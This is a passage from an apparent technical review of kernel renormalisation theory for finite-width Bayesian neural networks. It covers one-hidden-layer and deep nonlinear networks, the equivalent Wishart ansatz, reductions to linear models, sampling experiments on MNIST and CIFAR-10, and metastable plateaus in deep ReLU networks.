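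Most networks in use differ greatly from shaped networks, because their activation functions do not flatten towards a straight line as layers are added. Networks with residual connections are probably the most similar, since each block adds a correction to its input, though the correction need not be small. The data requirements are even further from practice. Ten hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 50,000 small colour photographs have $LP/N=500$, far outside the range of a first-order expansion, and the photographs have only 3,072 input variables each, so $P$ is about sixteen times $d$. Hanin and Zlokapa call the case of more examples than input variables an open problem.

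## One hidden layer of nonlinear units with as many examples as neurons

Li and Sompolinsky guessed that a ReLU network obeys the linear network's formula with the ReLU kernel substituted for the linear one. In *Statistical mechanics of deep learning beyond the infinite-width limit*, Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) derived that formula for one hidden layer of ordinary nonlinear units in the proportional regime. The derivation needs one approximation, about a sum over training examples, and deeper networks need further approximations.

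### From the weights to a single number

Fix the readout weights $a$ and ask how the $P$ training outputs vary as the hidden weights vary. The Fourier transform of their distribution, the average of $e^{-it\cdot f}$ for every list $t$ of $P$ numbers, determines the distribution completely. The hidden units are independent, so this average is a product:

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-i\,t\cdot f}\big]=\prod_{j=1}^N\mathbb E\big[e^{-i\,a_jS_j/\sqrt N}\big],\qquad S_j=\sum_{\mu=1}^Pt_\mu\,\varphi\big(h_j(x_\mu)\big).$$

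$S_j$ is the sum of one unit's activations over the training set, weighted by $t$. If $\varphi$ is odd, like tanh, $S_j$ has mean zero and variance $t^\top Kt/s^2$, where $K$ is the NNGP kernel.

With $P$ fixed, $a_jS_j/\sqrt N$ tends to zero as the network gets wider, and only the variance of $S_j$ matters. With $P$ proportional to $N$, $S_j$ is typically of order $\sqrt N$. The exponent is then of order 1, and the whole distribution of $S_j$ matters. Pacelli and colleagues treat $S_j$ as a Gaussian with the correct variance, a step known as a Gaussian equivalence. Each factor becomes $e^{-a_j^2\,t^\top Kt/2Ns^2}$, and the product is

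$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-i\,t\cdot f}\big]=e^{-\frac12Q\,t^\top Kt},\qquad Q=\frac1{Ns^2}\sum_{j=1}^Na_j^2 .$$

For fixed readout weights, the outputs are therefore Gaussian with covariance $QK$. The hidden weights have dropped out, and the $N$ readout weights matter only through their mean square, so a single order parameter is left. Under the prior, $Q$ averages 1 and fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/N}$. Combining its prior density with the fit to the labels gives the effective action, up to constants:

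$$S(Q)=\frac N2\,(Q-\log Q)+\frac12\log\det(QK+TI)+\frac12\,y^\top(QK+TI)^{-1}y .$$

When $N$ and $P$ are large, $Q$ settles at the minimum, and the renormalised kernel is $QK$. In the notation of the linear theory, $Q$ is $u/s^2$.

### When a sum over examples is Gaussian

The ordinary central limit theorem does not apply to $S_j$, because the terms of $S_j$ all depend on the same hidden weights and are therefore correlated. Breuer and Major proved in 1983 that a sum of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables still becomes Gaussian if the correlations decay fast enough.

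For a single input, the relative variance of $t^\top K_E\,t$ is $5/N$ in a ReLU layer and $2/N$ in a linear one. This gap shrinks quickly when $t$ is spread evenly over more orthogonal inputs, half with positive and half with negative sign. The ReLU value is $2.24/N$ for ten inputs and $2.02/N$ for a hundred, which is almost exactly the linear value.

The theorem leaves two gaps in the derivation. First, the calculation integrates over every list $t$, including lists concentrated on one or two examples, for which $S_j$ is as far from Gaussian as a single activation. The derivation assumes that these lists contribute little. Second, the theorem requires weak correlations, but the $P$ pre-activations of a unit are linear functions of only $d$ random weights, so they cannot be close to independent when $P$ is much larger than $d$. Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive power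 of a Bayesian effective action*, therefore call the equivalence informally justified and turn to numerical experiments.

ReLU is not odd, so its activations have a nonzero mean, and therefore so does $S_j$. That mean affects one of the $P$ directions and leaves the overall factor $Q$ unchanged at leading order.

### What the rescaling changes

At $T=0$, minimising the action gives a quadratic equation with the solution

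$$Q=\tfrac12\Big[(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha\,\hat r}\,\Big],\qquad \hat r=\frac1P\,y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

The number $\hat r$ compares the size of the labels with what $K$ leads one to expect. With as many examples as neurons, $Q$ is simply $\sqrt{\hat r}$. The mean prediction is

$$\bar f(x_*)=(Qk_*)^\top(QK)^{-1}y=k_*^\top K^{-1}y ,$$

so $Q$ cancels, and the finite network has the same mean prediction as the infinitely wide one. The variance is the infinite-width variance times $Q$. A finite network therefore has a lower expected error than an infinite one exactly when $\hat r$ is below 1.

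$Q$ still affects classification, because a single network's prediction is the mean plus its own deviation. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and the mean prediction for some test image is 0.6 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 88.5% of the trained networks classify the image correctly. If $Q$ halves the variance, 95.5% do.

At positive temperature, let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $K$ and $y_k$ the components of the labels along its eigenvectors. The minimum satisfies

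$$1-Q=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^P\frac{Q\lambda_k}{Q\lambda_k+T}\Big(1-\frac{y_k^2}{Q\lambda_k+T}\Big).$$

The first factor is the fraction of label pattern $k$ that the mean prediction recovers, so patterns with eigenvalues far below $T$ have little effect on $Q$. The effective load is then the number of patterns learned per neuron, which can be much smaller than $\alpha$. In this case $Q$ also changes the mean prediction, but only by replacing $T$ with $T/Q$.

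### Tests by sampling

Baglioni and colleagues compared the theory with networks of erf units, which have an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. The networks learned to separate two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or of grey-scale photographs (CIFAR-10). In one set of runs they kept $P=1000$ and varied the width $N$, and in another they varied both $P$ and $N$ while keeping $P/N=\tfrac14$.

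They sampled using Langevin dynamics in small discrete steps, and much of their work was checking that this gave the right distribution. A typical run had 50 million updates. They discarded the start of each run and estimated statistical errors by averaging over blocks long enough to be nearly independent. The step size mattered most at high temperature. Around $T=0.5$, steps that were too large pushed the measured loss beyond the infinite-width prediction, and the discrepancy disappeared at steps of $10^{-4}$. At $T=0.01$ the effect was negligible.

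The measured test loss followed the theory closely at all temperatures, widths and training-set sizes in the study, with small deviations only in the narrowest networks, as one would expect of a large-$N$ theory. At fixed $P$, finite-width networks had a lower loss than the infinite-width value on the digits and a higher loss on the photographs, and the difference shrank as the width grew. On the photographs, the loss curves for $T=0.03$ and $T=0.1$ crossed as the width changed, and the theory predicted the crossing.

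Reducing the prior variance of the readout weights always lowered the loss and gradually removed its dependence on width. The formula for $Q$ accounts for this at $T=0$, where the predictive variance falls with the prior variance, leaving a mean that is the same at every width.

These results are stronger evidence for the value of $Q$ than for the claim that nothing else about the hidden layer changes. At low temperature the mean prediction is nearly that of the infinite network, so the comparison mainly tests one factor in the variance. Baglioni and colleagues describe the agreement as strong but indirect evidence for global rescaling, and say that the similarity between internal representations still needs to be compared.

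### Several outputs and a change of shape

A network with $D$ outputs, say one per class, has a readout vector $a^{(b)}$ of $N$ weights for each output $b$. For fixed readouts, the Gaussian equivalence now gives outputs $b$ and $c$ the covariance $Q_{bc}K$, where

$$Q_{bc}=\frac1{Ns^2}\,a^{(b)}\cdot a^{(c)} .$$

The order parameter $Q$ is a $D\times D$ matrix, and the renormalised kernel is its Kronecker product with $K$, as for linear networks with several outputs. The term $Q-\log Q$ in the action becomes $\operatorname{Tr}Q-\log\det Q$. Because the entries of $Q$ differ, the full kernel changes shape. At infinite width, $Q$ is the identity and the network behaves like $D$ separate networks, a weakness that Neal noticed in the 1990s.

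Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) checked both the test loss and the matrix in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*. They trained networks on 1,000 images from up to ten classes, at $T=0.01$. With $N=1000$, the readout vectors of cars, ships and trucks had overlaps of about $-0.1$ with one another, in agreement with the theory. With ten times as many neurons as examples, the overlaps between different classes were very small.

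The sign is negative because cars and trucks look alike and produce similar hidden activations, so the network can tell them apart only if their readout vectors point in different directions. In the formula, the sign comes from $K^{-1}$. For one car and one truck with similarity 0.5, on a scale where each has similarity 1 with itself, $K^{-1}$ has entries $4/3$ on the diagonal and $-2/3$ off it. With labels of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the negative off-diagonal entries pull the two readouts towards a negative overlap.

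As in linear networks, the matrix cancels from the mean prediction at $T=0$, so this kind of feature learning brings little practical gain. Baglioni and colleagues, who call this consequence "somewhat disappointing", trained ReLU networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and tuned the settings carefully. On photographs, the best infinitely wide network did about as well as these networks, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 with roughly 15 examples per neuron. The equivalence broke down on an artificial task with only 12 input variables, where $P$ was much larger than $d$.

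### Reusing what a hidden layer has learned

In transfer learning, a network trained on a source task provides the starting point for a related target task. This cannot help at infinite width, because training on the source task leaves the hidden layer statistically the same as a random one. At finite width, as in linear networks, training strengthens the hidden kernel along the pattern of the source labels, which can help on a target task with similar labels.

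*Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect with the Franz–Parisi method from spin-glass theory, which describes one system held close to a typical state of another. Here the second system is the network trained on the source task. The calculation gives a renormalised kernel between source and target examples, which measures how related the tasks are and determines whether transfer improves or harms generalisation.

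*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) studies networks that learn tasks in sequence and may forget the earlier ones. Its order parameters measure how similar the tasks are. If each task has its own readout, the network undergoes a phase transition when the tasks become dissimilar enough, beyond which it remembers the old tasks but fails to generalise on the new one. Baglioni and colleagues count transfer and continual learning among the settings where the kernel changes shape, not only size.

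### Random teachers and the reduction to a linear model

The most serious objection to the proportional regime comes from theorists who study it with artificial data. They draw Gaussian inputs with independent entries and label them with a teacher, a random network with the same architecture as the student. The input dimension $d$, the width and the number of examples all grow in proportion. They study the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any algorithm could achieve in learning the teacher. A student reaches it by averaging over every network consistent with the data, given the teacher's architecture and prior.

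Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, conjectured that this error is the same as for a noisy linear teacher. One can see why in the kernel. Two random inputs have a normalised overlap $c$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.03 for $d=1000$. For erf units with $s^2=1$ and inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the kernel between different inputs is

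$$\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2c}3\approx0.424\,c+0.031\,c^3 .$$

At $c=0.03$ the cubic term is less than a ten-thousandth of the linear one. On the diagonal, where $c=1$, the kernel is 0.465, about 0.040 more than the linear term's 0.424. The NNGP kernel is therefore almost exactly a linear kernel plus 0.040 times the identity, and regression with it is linear regression with a little extra regularisation.

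The kernel argument covers only networks whose hidden layer stays random. The stronger claim is that even training the hidden weights optimally does not help. No method can learn the teacher's nonlinear part from a number of examples proportional to $d$, so it acts as noise with variance 0.040, about 9% of the variance of the teacher's output. According to Cui and colleagues, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) reaches the optimum if the penalty matches the noise-to-signal ratio, here about 0.095. They also trained networks of 1,500 units by gradient descent on teachers with 700 units and 500 input variables, and none beat the linear optimum.

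In *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture for any fixed depth, assuming odd activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives. They interpolate between the network and one in which a noisy linear layer replaces the last hidden layer, show that the information the data carry about the teacher hardly changes along the way, and repeat this until no hidden layer is left. When all layers have comparable width, the total change is at most of order $\big(1+\sqrt{P/N}+P/N\big)/\sqrt N$. This bound vanishes whenever $P$ grows more slowly than $N^{3/2}$, so the reduction extends beyond the proportional regime.

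### Examples in proportion to the number of weights

A teacher with $N$ hidden units and $d$ inputs has about $Nd$ weights, so when $d$ is proportional to $N$, learning its individual neurons should take on the order of $N^2$ examples. Cui and colleagues tested this with 30 input variables and a teacher of 20 hidden units. Once the number of examples $P$ was of order $d^2$, a network of 30 units trained with Adam learned the teacher to within a squared error of about $10^{-5}$. Kernel regression learned only a quadratic approximation, and its error was about a thousand times larger.

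Theorists have since solved parts of this regime. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) gives a closed formula for the optimal error when the hidden units square their input. For general activation functions, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) identifies two phases. In the universal phase, the student does not recover the teacher's neurons, and the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights. In the specialisation phase, which needs more data, the student's hidden units align with individual units of the teacher. The same group's follow-up, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), adds that practical algorithms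 may struggle to find the specialised solution even when the data determine it.

### Structured data

Photographs and digits are not independent Gaussian vectors, and two images of the same digit can easily have an overlap of 0.5 at any resolution. At that overlap, the cubic term of the erf kernel is about 2% of the linear term, almost 300 times the ratio at $c=0.03$, and thousands of kernel entries have this excess at once. The linear reduction therefore does not apply, and the NNGP kernel of a real data set can represent nonlinear functions. The effective action takes the actual kernel matrix as input and needs no model of the data, whereas Camilli and colleagues deliberately chose structureless inputs to isolate the effect of the architecture.

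This reply is right about the kernel's nonlinearity, but the Breuer–Major theorem does not allow strong overlaps between inputs. The Gaussian equivalence is therefore best justified on data where the network reduces to a linear model, and least justified on data where the network is interesting. The case for the theory on real images thus depends on the sampling experiments, which use about a thousand examples each. The reply also does not restore feature learning in any strong sense, since at $T=0$ the mean prediction is still regression with the fixed kernel $K$.

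Realistic data sets can also be closer to the quadratic regime than the scaling suggests. A layer of 1,000 units on 28-by-28 digits has 784,000 hidden weights, and the 60,000 images of the standard training set equal about 8% of that number. When $P$ approaches the number of weights, fully connected networks can develop localised, convolution-like weights, which the multi-output study acknowledges its theory cannot describe. The ReLU formula of Li and Sompolinsky also failed when $P$ approached the number of weights.

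## Deep nonlinear networks: the equivalent Wishart approximation

In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden units receive the fixed input kernel. In a deeper network, every later layer receives a kernel that depends on the random weights below it, and the activation function distorts those random variations between layers. Li and Sompolinsky's formula for deep ReLU networks did not account for this distortion, yet it was reasonably accurate up to about five layers. In a 2026 paper, Baglioni and colleagues derive the same formula for general activation functions from one explicit assumption about random matrices, and compare it with sampled networks of up to about ten hidden layers.

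### A chain of random kernels

Given the empirical kernel of one layer, the pre-activations of the next layer are Gaussian at any width, so a random network can be described as a chain of random matrices. The chain starts with the input kernel $K_0$. Each of the $N$ units in the first hidden layer has a vector of $P$ pre-activations, drawn from a Gaussian with covariance $K_0$. Applying $\varphi$ to every entry, averaging the outer products of the resulting vectors over the units and multiplying by $s^2$ gives $K_E^{(1)}$, the covariance for the second layer. After $L$ such steps, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $K_E^{(L)}$, given that kernel.

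The weights have dropped out, but $L$ matrices of size $P\times P$ have replaced them, and nobody has a usable formula for their distribution when $\varphi$ is nonlinear. In a linear network each one is a Wishart matrix. For example, if two inputs have similarity 0.5, on a scale where each has similarity 1 with itself, the corresponding entry has a standard deviation of about 0.08 at $N=200$. Deep linear networks are solvable because the average over networks involves the last kernel only through $t^\top K_E^{(L)}t$, where $t$ is a list of $P$ numbers, and Wishart matrices have a contraction property. For any fixed $t$ and Wishart matrix $W$, $t^\top W t$ has the same distribution as $t^\top \mathbb{E}[W]\,t$ multiplied by a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom divided by $N$.

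### The assumption

Write $F$ for one step of the infinite-width recursion, which replaces each kernel entry with $s^2\,\mathbb E[\varphi(u)\varphi(v)]$. Applying $F$ to $K_0$ once for each hidden layer gives the NNGP kernel $K$. In a network with two hidden layers, $K_E^{(2)}$ has mean $F(K_E^{(1)})$ for a given first-layer kernel. Treating it as Wishart around that mean, one gets

$$t^\top K_E^{(2)}t=q_2\;t^\top F\big(K_E^{(1)}\big)\,t ,$$

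where $q_2$ is a chi-squared variable divided by $N$. This is the Gaussian equivalence from the theory of one hidden layer, in different language.

The next step is new. $F(K_E^{(1)})$ is a nonlinear function of a random matrix, applied entry by entry, and it is the kernel that would result if every layer above the first were infinitely wide. Baglioni and colleagues assume that this matrix also fluctuates like a Wishart matrix with $N$ degrees of freedom, around the mean $F(F(K_0))=K$. The true mean differs from $K$ by terms of order $1/N$, which they neglect. Repeating the step for $L$ layers gives

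$$t^\top K_E^{(L)}t=q_1q_2\cdots q_L\;t^\top K\,t ,$$

with independent $q_\ell$ that do not depend on $t$ or on the data. They call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). It does not require any layer's kernel to be exactly Wishart. The contraction property only has to hold for the lists $t$ that dominate the average over networks.

The assumption can be quite accurate. For example, suppose the units are erf, $s^2=1$, the inputs are orthogonal with length $\sqrt d$, and the list $t$ is spread evenly over many of them. If the first kernel is 10% too strong along $t$, applying $F$ leaves the next one about 9.6% too strong. A linear layer would pass on the full 10%, so the erf layer is almost linear in this respect.

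One objection is that the theory leaves out the nonzero mean of ReLU activations. This mattered little with one hidden layer because the mean affects only one direction. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the same holds at every layer. They compared the theory with a version that includes the mean and found small differences, which appeared only at about 50 examples.

The other objection is that the theorem behind the Gaussian equivalence fails when inputs strongly resemble one another. Baglioni and colleagues examine a data set in which every pair of inputs has the same overlap. Along the direction that weights all examples equally, the contraction property is wrong at leading order, because erf activations are bounded and a chi-squared variable is not. But this direction changes the logarithm of the partition function only by about $\log P$, whereas the other $P-1$ directions contribute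 an amount proportional to $P$. Sampled networks with an overlap of 0.5 agreed with the theory. This only partly answers the objection for photographs, which have many strong directions instead of one.

### An action with one number per layer

Combining the chi-squared densities with the fit to the labels gives the effective action

$$S(q_1,\dots,q_L)=\frac N2\sum_{\ell=1}^L(q_\ell-\log q_\ell)+\frac12\log\det(QK+TI)+\frac12\,y^\top(QK+TI)^{-1}y,\qquad Q=\prod_{\ell=1}^Lq_\ell .$$

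The renormalised kernel is $QK$. With one hidden layer, the action is that of Pacelli and colleagues, and for ReLU units it gives Li and Sompolinsky's formula. If all layers have the same width, the $q_\ell$ are equal at the minimum, because equal values have the smallest sum for a fixed product. Finding the minimum then means searching over one number, which takes negligible computing compared with sampling the networks.

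At $T=0$, setting every $q_\ell$ to $q$ leaves

$$S(q)=\frac N2\Big[Lq+L(\alpha-1)\log q+\frac{\alpha\,\hat r}{q^L}\Big]+\text{const},\qquad \hat r=\frac1P\,y^\top K^{-1}y ,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1-q=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\hat r}{q^L}\Big).$$

With $u=s^2q$ and $r=s^{2L}\hat r$, this is the equation for deep linear networks. The nonlinearity enters only through the kernel $K$ inside $\hat r$.

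As in the linear case, $Q$ moves from 1 towards $\hat r$ as $\alpha$ grows, and it does so faster in deeper networks. For $\hat r=2$, $Q$ is halfway between 1 and $\hat r$ at $\alpha=1.5$ with one hidden layer, at $\alpha=0.25$ with five and at $\alpha=0.12$ with ten. The product $L\alpha$ therefore controls the size of the finite-width effects. At $T=0$ the mean prediction again equals that of the infinitely wide network, and only the variance changes, by the factor $Q$.

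### Why the tails of the prior matter

A Gaussian approximation of the fluctuations of $q_\ell$ around 1 may not be enough, because the data can push $q_\ell$ far outside its typical range under the prior, where its standard deviation is 0.1 at $N=200$. For one hidden layer with $N=P=200$ and $\hat r=4$, doubling the kernel to $q=2$ makes the labels more probable by a factor of about $e^{131}$, which easily outweighs the low prior probability of a ten-standard-deviation fluctuation. The minimum is exactly at $q=2$.

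Theorists use large deviation theory to calculate probabilities of this kind, which shrink exponentially with $N$. Here the probability of a value $q$ behaves like $e^{-N I(q)}$, with the rate function

$$I(q)=\tfrac12(q-1-\log q).$$

At $N=200$, the kernel doubles with probability about $e^{-31}$ and halves with probability about $e^{-19}$, whereas the Gaussian approximation gives $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-12.5}$. With $L$ layers, the rate function of the product is $L\,I(Q^{1/L})$, so with five layers the probability of doubling rises to about $e^{-5}$. When $P$ is proportional to $N$, the fit to the data also changes probabilities by factors exponential in $N$, so an error in the tail of the prior changes the predicted kernel.

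Baglioni and colleagues measured these tails. Plain sampling of random networks would almost never reach them, so they sampled from a distorted prior that favours extreme values of $Q$, increased the distortion in small steps and reconstructed the original probabilities from the steps. They used the true network for the calculation and the ansatz only to help choose the range of distortions.

The measured rate functions rose steeply below $Q=1$ and slowly above it, as the ansatz predicts, and were far from the Gaussian parabola. For erf networks with three and five layers on images, large values of $Q$ were slightly rarer than predicted. For ReLU networks the deviations were larger, and extreme values on both sides were more common than predicted.

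### Learning curves of sampled networks

The main tests used 200 units per layer, up to about ten hidden layers and up to 500 training examples, at $T=0.1$. The tasks were to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 (MNIST) or cars and planes in grey-scale photographs (CIFAR-10), and to learn a linear rule from 300-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Baglioni and colleagues set $s^2=1$ for erf and the critical $s^2=2$ for ReLU. They sampled mainly with Langevin dynamics, and often repeated the runs with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights momentum and corrects for the error of finite steps.

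They summarise the agreement with a number called $R^2$. For each measured loss they take the relative error of the theory and the relative error of the infinite-width prediction, and then compute

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the theory}}{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the infinite-width limit}} .$$

$R^2$ is the share of the finite-width effect that the theory explains. A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the infinite-width prediction.

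| Activation | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Erf | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

These values are averages over the three data sets. They are impressive for a theory without adjustable constants, but $R^2$ is lenient when the infinite-width limit is far off. If that limit is off by 50% and the theory by 8%, $R^2$ is still 0.97. For erf networks on Gaussian data with 500 examples, the deeper networks' test errors differed from the theory by up to 5–8%.

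The theory also matched sampled predictions for individual test images, which is a harder test. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers and 500 photographs, two independent sampling runs agreed with each other and with the theory on the mean and spread of the predictions for each image.

With several outputs, the $q_\ell$ become matrices, as in linear networks. Baglioni and colleagues trained erf networks on all ten classes of FashionMNIST, with 250 units per layer, 500 examples and one to five hidden layers. Here $Q$ is a symmetric $10\times10$ matrix with 55 independent entries. With squared loss, training and test error both fell with depth, and the predicted test error stayed within 5% of the measured value.

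They also trained the same networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises low probability on the correct class. With this loss the integral over the outputs is no longer Gaussian, so they approximated it by a Gaussian around its peak. As depth grew from one layer to five, training accuracy rose from 93% to over 99% while test accuracy fell from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduced both trends, and it also extends to convolutional networks, where the kernel can change shape even with a single output.

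### A crossing at three layers

On Gaussian data, the test error of ReLU networks crossed the infinite-width curve near $L=3$ at two of the four training-set sizes, and the sampled networks followed the theory through the crossing. An idealised case shows how this can happen. Take ReLU units with $s^2=2$ and orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. The NNGP kernel makes unrelated inputs more similar with depth, so labels that distinguish them become harder to produce and $\hat r$ grows. At $\alpha=1$ the equation for $q$ has the solution $Q=\hat r^{L/(L+1)}$:

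| Hidden layers | $\hat r$ | $Q$ at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.70 |

Finite networks therefore have a lower predictive variance than infinitely wide ones with one or two layers, and a higher variance with three or more.

Baglioni and colleagues take the crossing as evidence against a first-order correction. To first order, an error $A$ has the form $A_0+\alpha L\,A_1$, where $A_0$ is the infinite-width value and $A_1$ is a constant. The correction then has the same sign at every depth, so the corrected curve cannot cross $A_0$.

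The argument depends on $A_1$ being constant. In the idealised case, the first-order formula is $Q\approx1+\alpha L(\hat r-1)$, which also gives a crossing because $\hat r-1$ changes sign with depth. The crossing therefore rules out only first-order corrections with a fixed coefficient. The others fail because $\alpha L$ is too large. At five layers and $\alpha=1$, the formula above gives 5.5, whereas the full equation gives 1.70.

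### Slow drift on random data

The theory has two known failures, both at large depth and large $\alpha$. In one, the predictions worsen gradually with depth. On Gaussian data with 500 examples and 200 units per layer ($\alpha=2.5$), the predictions for ReLU networks are very good at one layer and deteriorate beyond three, as one would expect when an approximation is repeated at every layer. Camilli and colleagues, who reduced random teacher networks to linear models layer by layer, have an error bound proportional to $L/\sqrt N$, and Baglioni and colleagues expect the same dependence on $L$ here.

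On digits and photographs, the theory remained accurate at the same $\alpha$ and depths beyond three. This is odd, because the Gaussian equivalence is easiest to justify for random inputs. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that an error in the width of the rate function may accumulate over the layers, or that the true prior may treat some directions differently from others. They do not determine which, and they expect the theory to deviate on images too at greater depths.

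### A plateau that lasts millions of steps

The other failure appears suddenly as depth increases. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the cars and planes at $T=0.01$ and $\alpha=2.5$. The results followed the theory up to five hidden layers, but from six layers on, the training and test losses both fell well below the prediction. The drop became sharper when $N$ and $P$ were raised together, so it is not an artefact of small networks that will vanish in the proportional limit.

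During a run, the loss first settled at a plateau and fluctuated around it as if the network had reached equilibrium, then fell to a lower level and never returned. With Langevin dynamics, the plateau could last for millions of updates. Averages taken on the plateau matched the equivalent Wishart theory and continued the trend from shallower networks. The theory therefore seems to describe a metastable state.

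Baglioni and colleagues knew of no mechanism in the literature that would explain this. The theory has only one minimum, so the lower state must involve something that a single factor $Q$ cannot describe. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a possibly related effect. In its theory of deep networks that learn from a teacher network, hidden units align with those of the teacher in separate transitions, starting with the layers nearest the input, and training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions that coexist with the better ones. But these transitions require about as many examples as weights, whereas the drop occurred with 500 examples in a six-layer network with 200 units per layer and 784 input pixels, which has about 357,000 weights.

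*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests another possible explanation for the plateau. Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. The paper attributes it to a penalty on large weights, which can create several coexisting states and trap a network in an inaccurate one until training noise carries it over a barrier. The paper predicts higher barriers in deeper networks. The ReLU plateau may have a similar cause, since it appears only in deep networks and the Gaussian prior in Langevin sampling is also a penalty on large weights. However, the paper's results come mainly from a simplified model, and testing this explanation would require measuring how the plateau's length depends on temperature, depth and width.

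### How far to trust a sampler

The plateau matters beyond this theory because researchers on kernel renormalisation test their formulas mostly against sampled networks. Baglioni and colleagues used two standard checks of convergence. The blocking method averages measurements over longer and longer blocks until the estimated error stops growing, which indicates that the blocks are independent. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between independent runs with the variation within each run, and a value near 1 means the runs agree.

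These checks detected one bad case, with 2,500 units per layer under mean-field scaling. Two runs of eight million steps gave a Gelman–Rubin value of about 1.4, and the error estimate never levelled off. However, the blocking method detected no problem on the metastable plateau, and a run stopped there would have appeared to agree well with the theory.

*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) shows the same problem on a test distribution where the right answer is known. The distribution has a broad region with 10% of the probability and a narrow spike with the other 90%. Tempering, a common method that starts from the prior and gradually increases the influence of the data, missed the spike. Its estimate of the logarithm of the partition function was too low by 2.3, which is the logarithm of ten. Its effective sample size (roughly the number of independent samples) still looked acceptable,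 because it described only the region that the sampler had visited.

Baglioni and colleagues repeated their deep ReLU runs with four samplers, two based on gradients, one on random proposals and one on momentum. All four gave the same results, which rules out an error peculiar to one algorithm. But every run moved from the plateau to the lower state and none went back, so the runs cannot show how probable each state is or whether a third state lies beyond the second. Comparing the two states' partition functions would answer the first question.

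Yallup's method is designed to cross abrupt transitions by lowering the allowed energy step by step. A scan of small tanh networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, on five tables of real data, showed no sign of such a transition. This doesn't conflict with the ReLU result, which needs at least six layers. However, the method already had a small bias at 10,000 dimensions on a simple Gaussian test, and the network with the plateau has over thirty times as many dimensions.

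There is good evidence that sampling is reliable for shallower networks and moderate $\alpha$. Independent runs agreed even for networks with about a million weights, perhaps because the quantities of interest depend only on the outputs, whose number is proportional to $P$. Baglioni and colleagues estimate that sampling networks with 10,000 units and 10,000 examples would be feasible at $\alpha\approx1$.

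### Standard and mean-field scaling

Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and widths of up to 4,000, trained on 1,000 photographs of cars and planes. For the mean-field networks they lowered the temperature in proportion to $1/N$, as this scaling requires. The theory predicted the test error well under both scalings. The mean-field result is surprising because the theory only rescales a fixed kernel, while the features of a mean-field network change strongly during training even at infinite width.

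Mean-field networks had a clearly lower error than standard ones, and almost all of the gain came from a lower variance between sampled networks. The error of their mean prediction was about the same. The theory explains why. Mean-field scaling makes the output smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$ and so divides the prior kernel by $N$. This multiplies $\hat r$ by $N$, and at $T=0$ the equation becomes

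$$q^L(q+\alpha-1)=P\,\hat r ,$$

while the renormalised kernel is $(Q/N)K$. Taking $\hat r=0.75$ for four layers and $P=1000$, one gets these factors:

| Width $N$ | Standard scaling, $Q$ | Mean-field scaling, $Q/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

For $N=4000$ the mean-field value of $Q$ in this example is about 237, close to the 238.5 that Baglioni and colleagues calculate for their data. The data enlarge the kernel more than two-hundredfold, but the prior has shrunk it by a factor of 4,000, so the predictions of different networks are close together. The kernel's overall scale cancels from the mean prediction at $T=0$. If the theory is right, averaging the predictions of many standard networks would give nearly the same gain.

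In the mean-field network with 4,000 units, the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer split into clear blocks, one for each class. The renormalised kernel had no such blocks but still predicted the outputs. In deep linear networks, a label pattern in the hidden kernel cancels from the mean prediction, and something similar seems to happen here. A visible change in a network's features is therefore poor evidence that its average prediction has improved.

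This result covers one task with two classes, and some of the mean-field runs had not fully converged. Baglioni and colleagues say other tasks may show a real difference in the mean prediction, and they plan to look for such tasks. A single factor $Q$ could not explain such a difference at $T=0$, but theories that let the whole kernel matrix adapt to the data could. Baglioni and colleagues propose their formula as the baseline for those theories because it already explains most of the gap between finite and infinite networks.

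## Convolutional networks: renormalisation patch by patch

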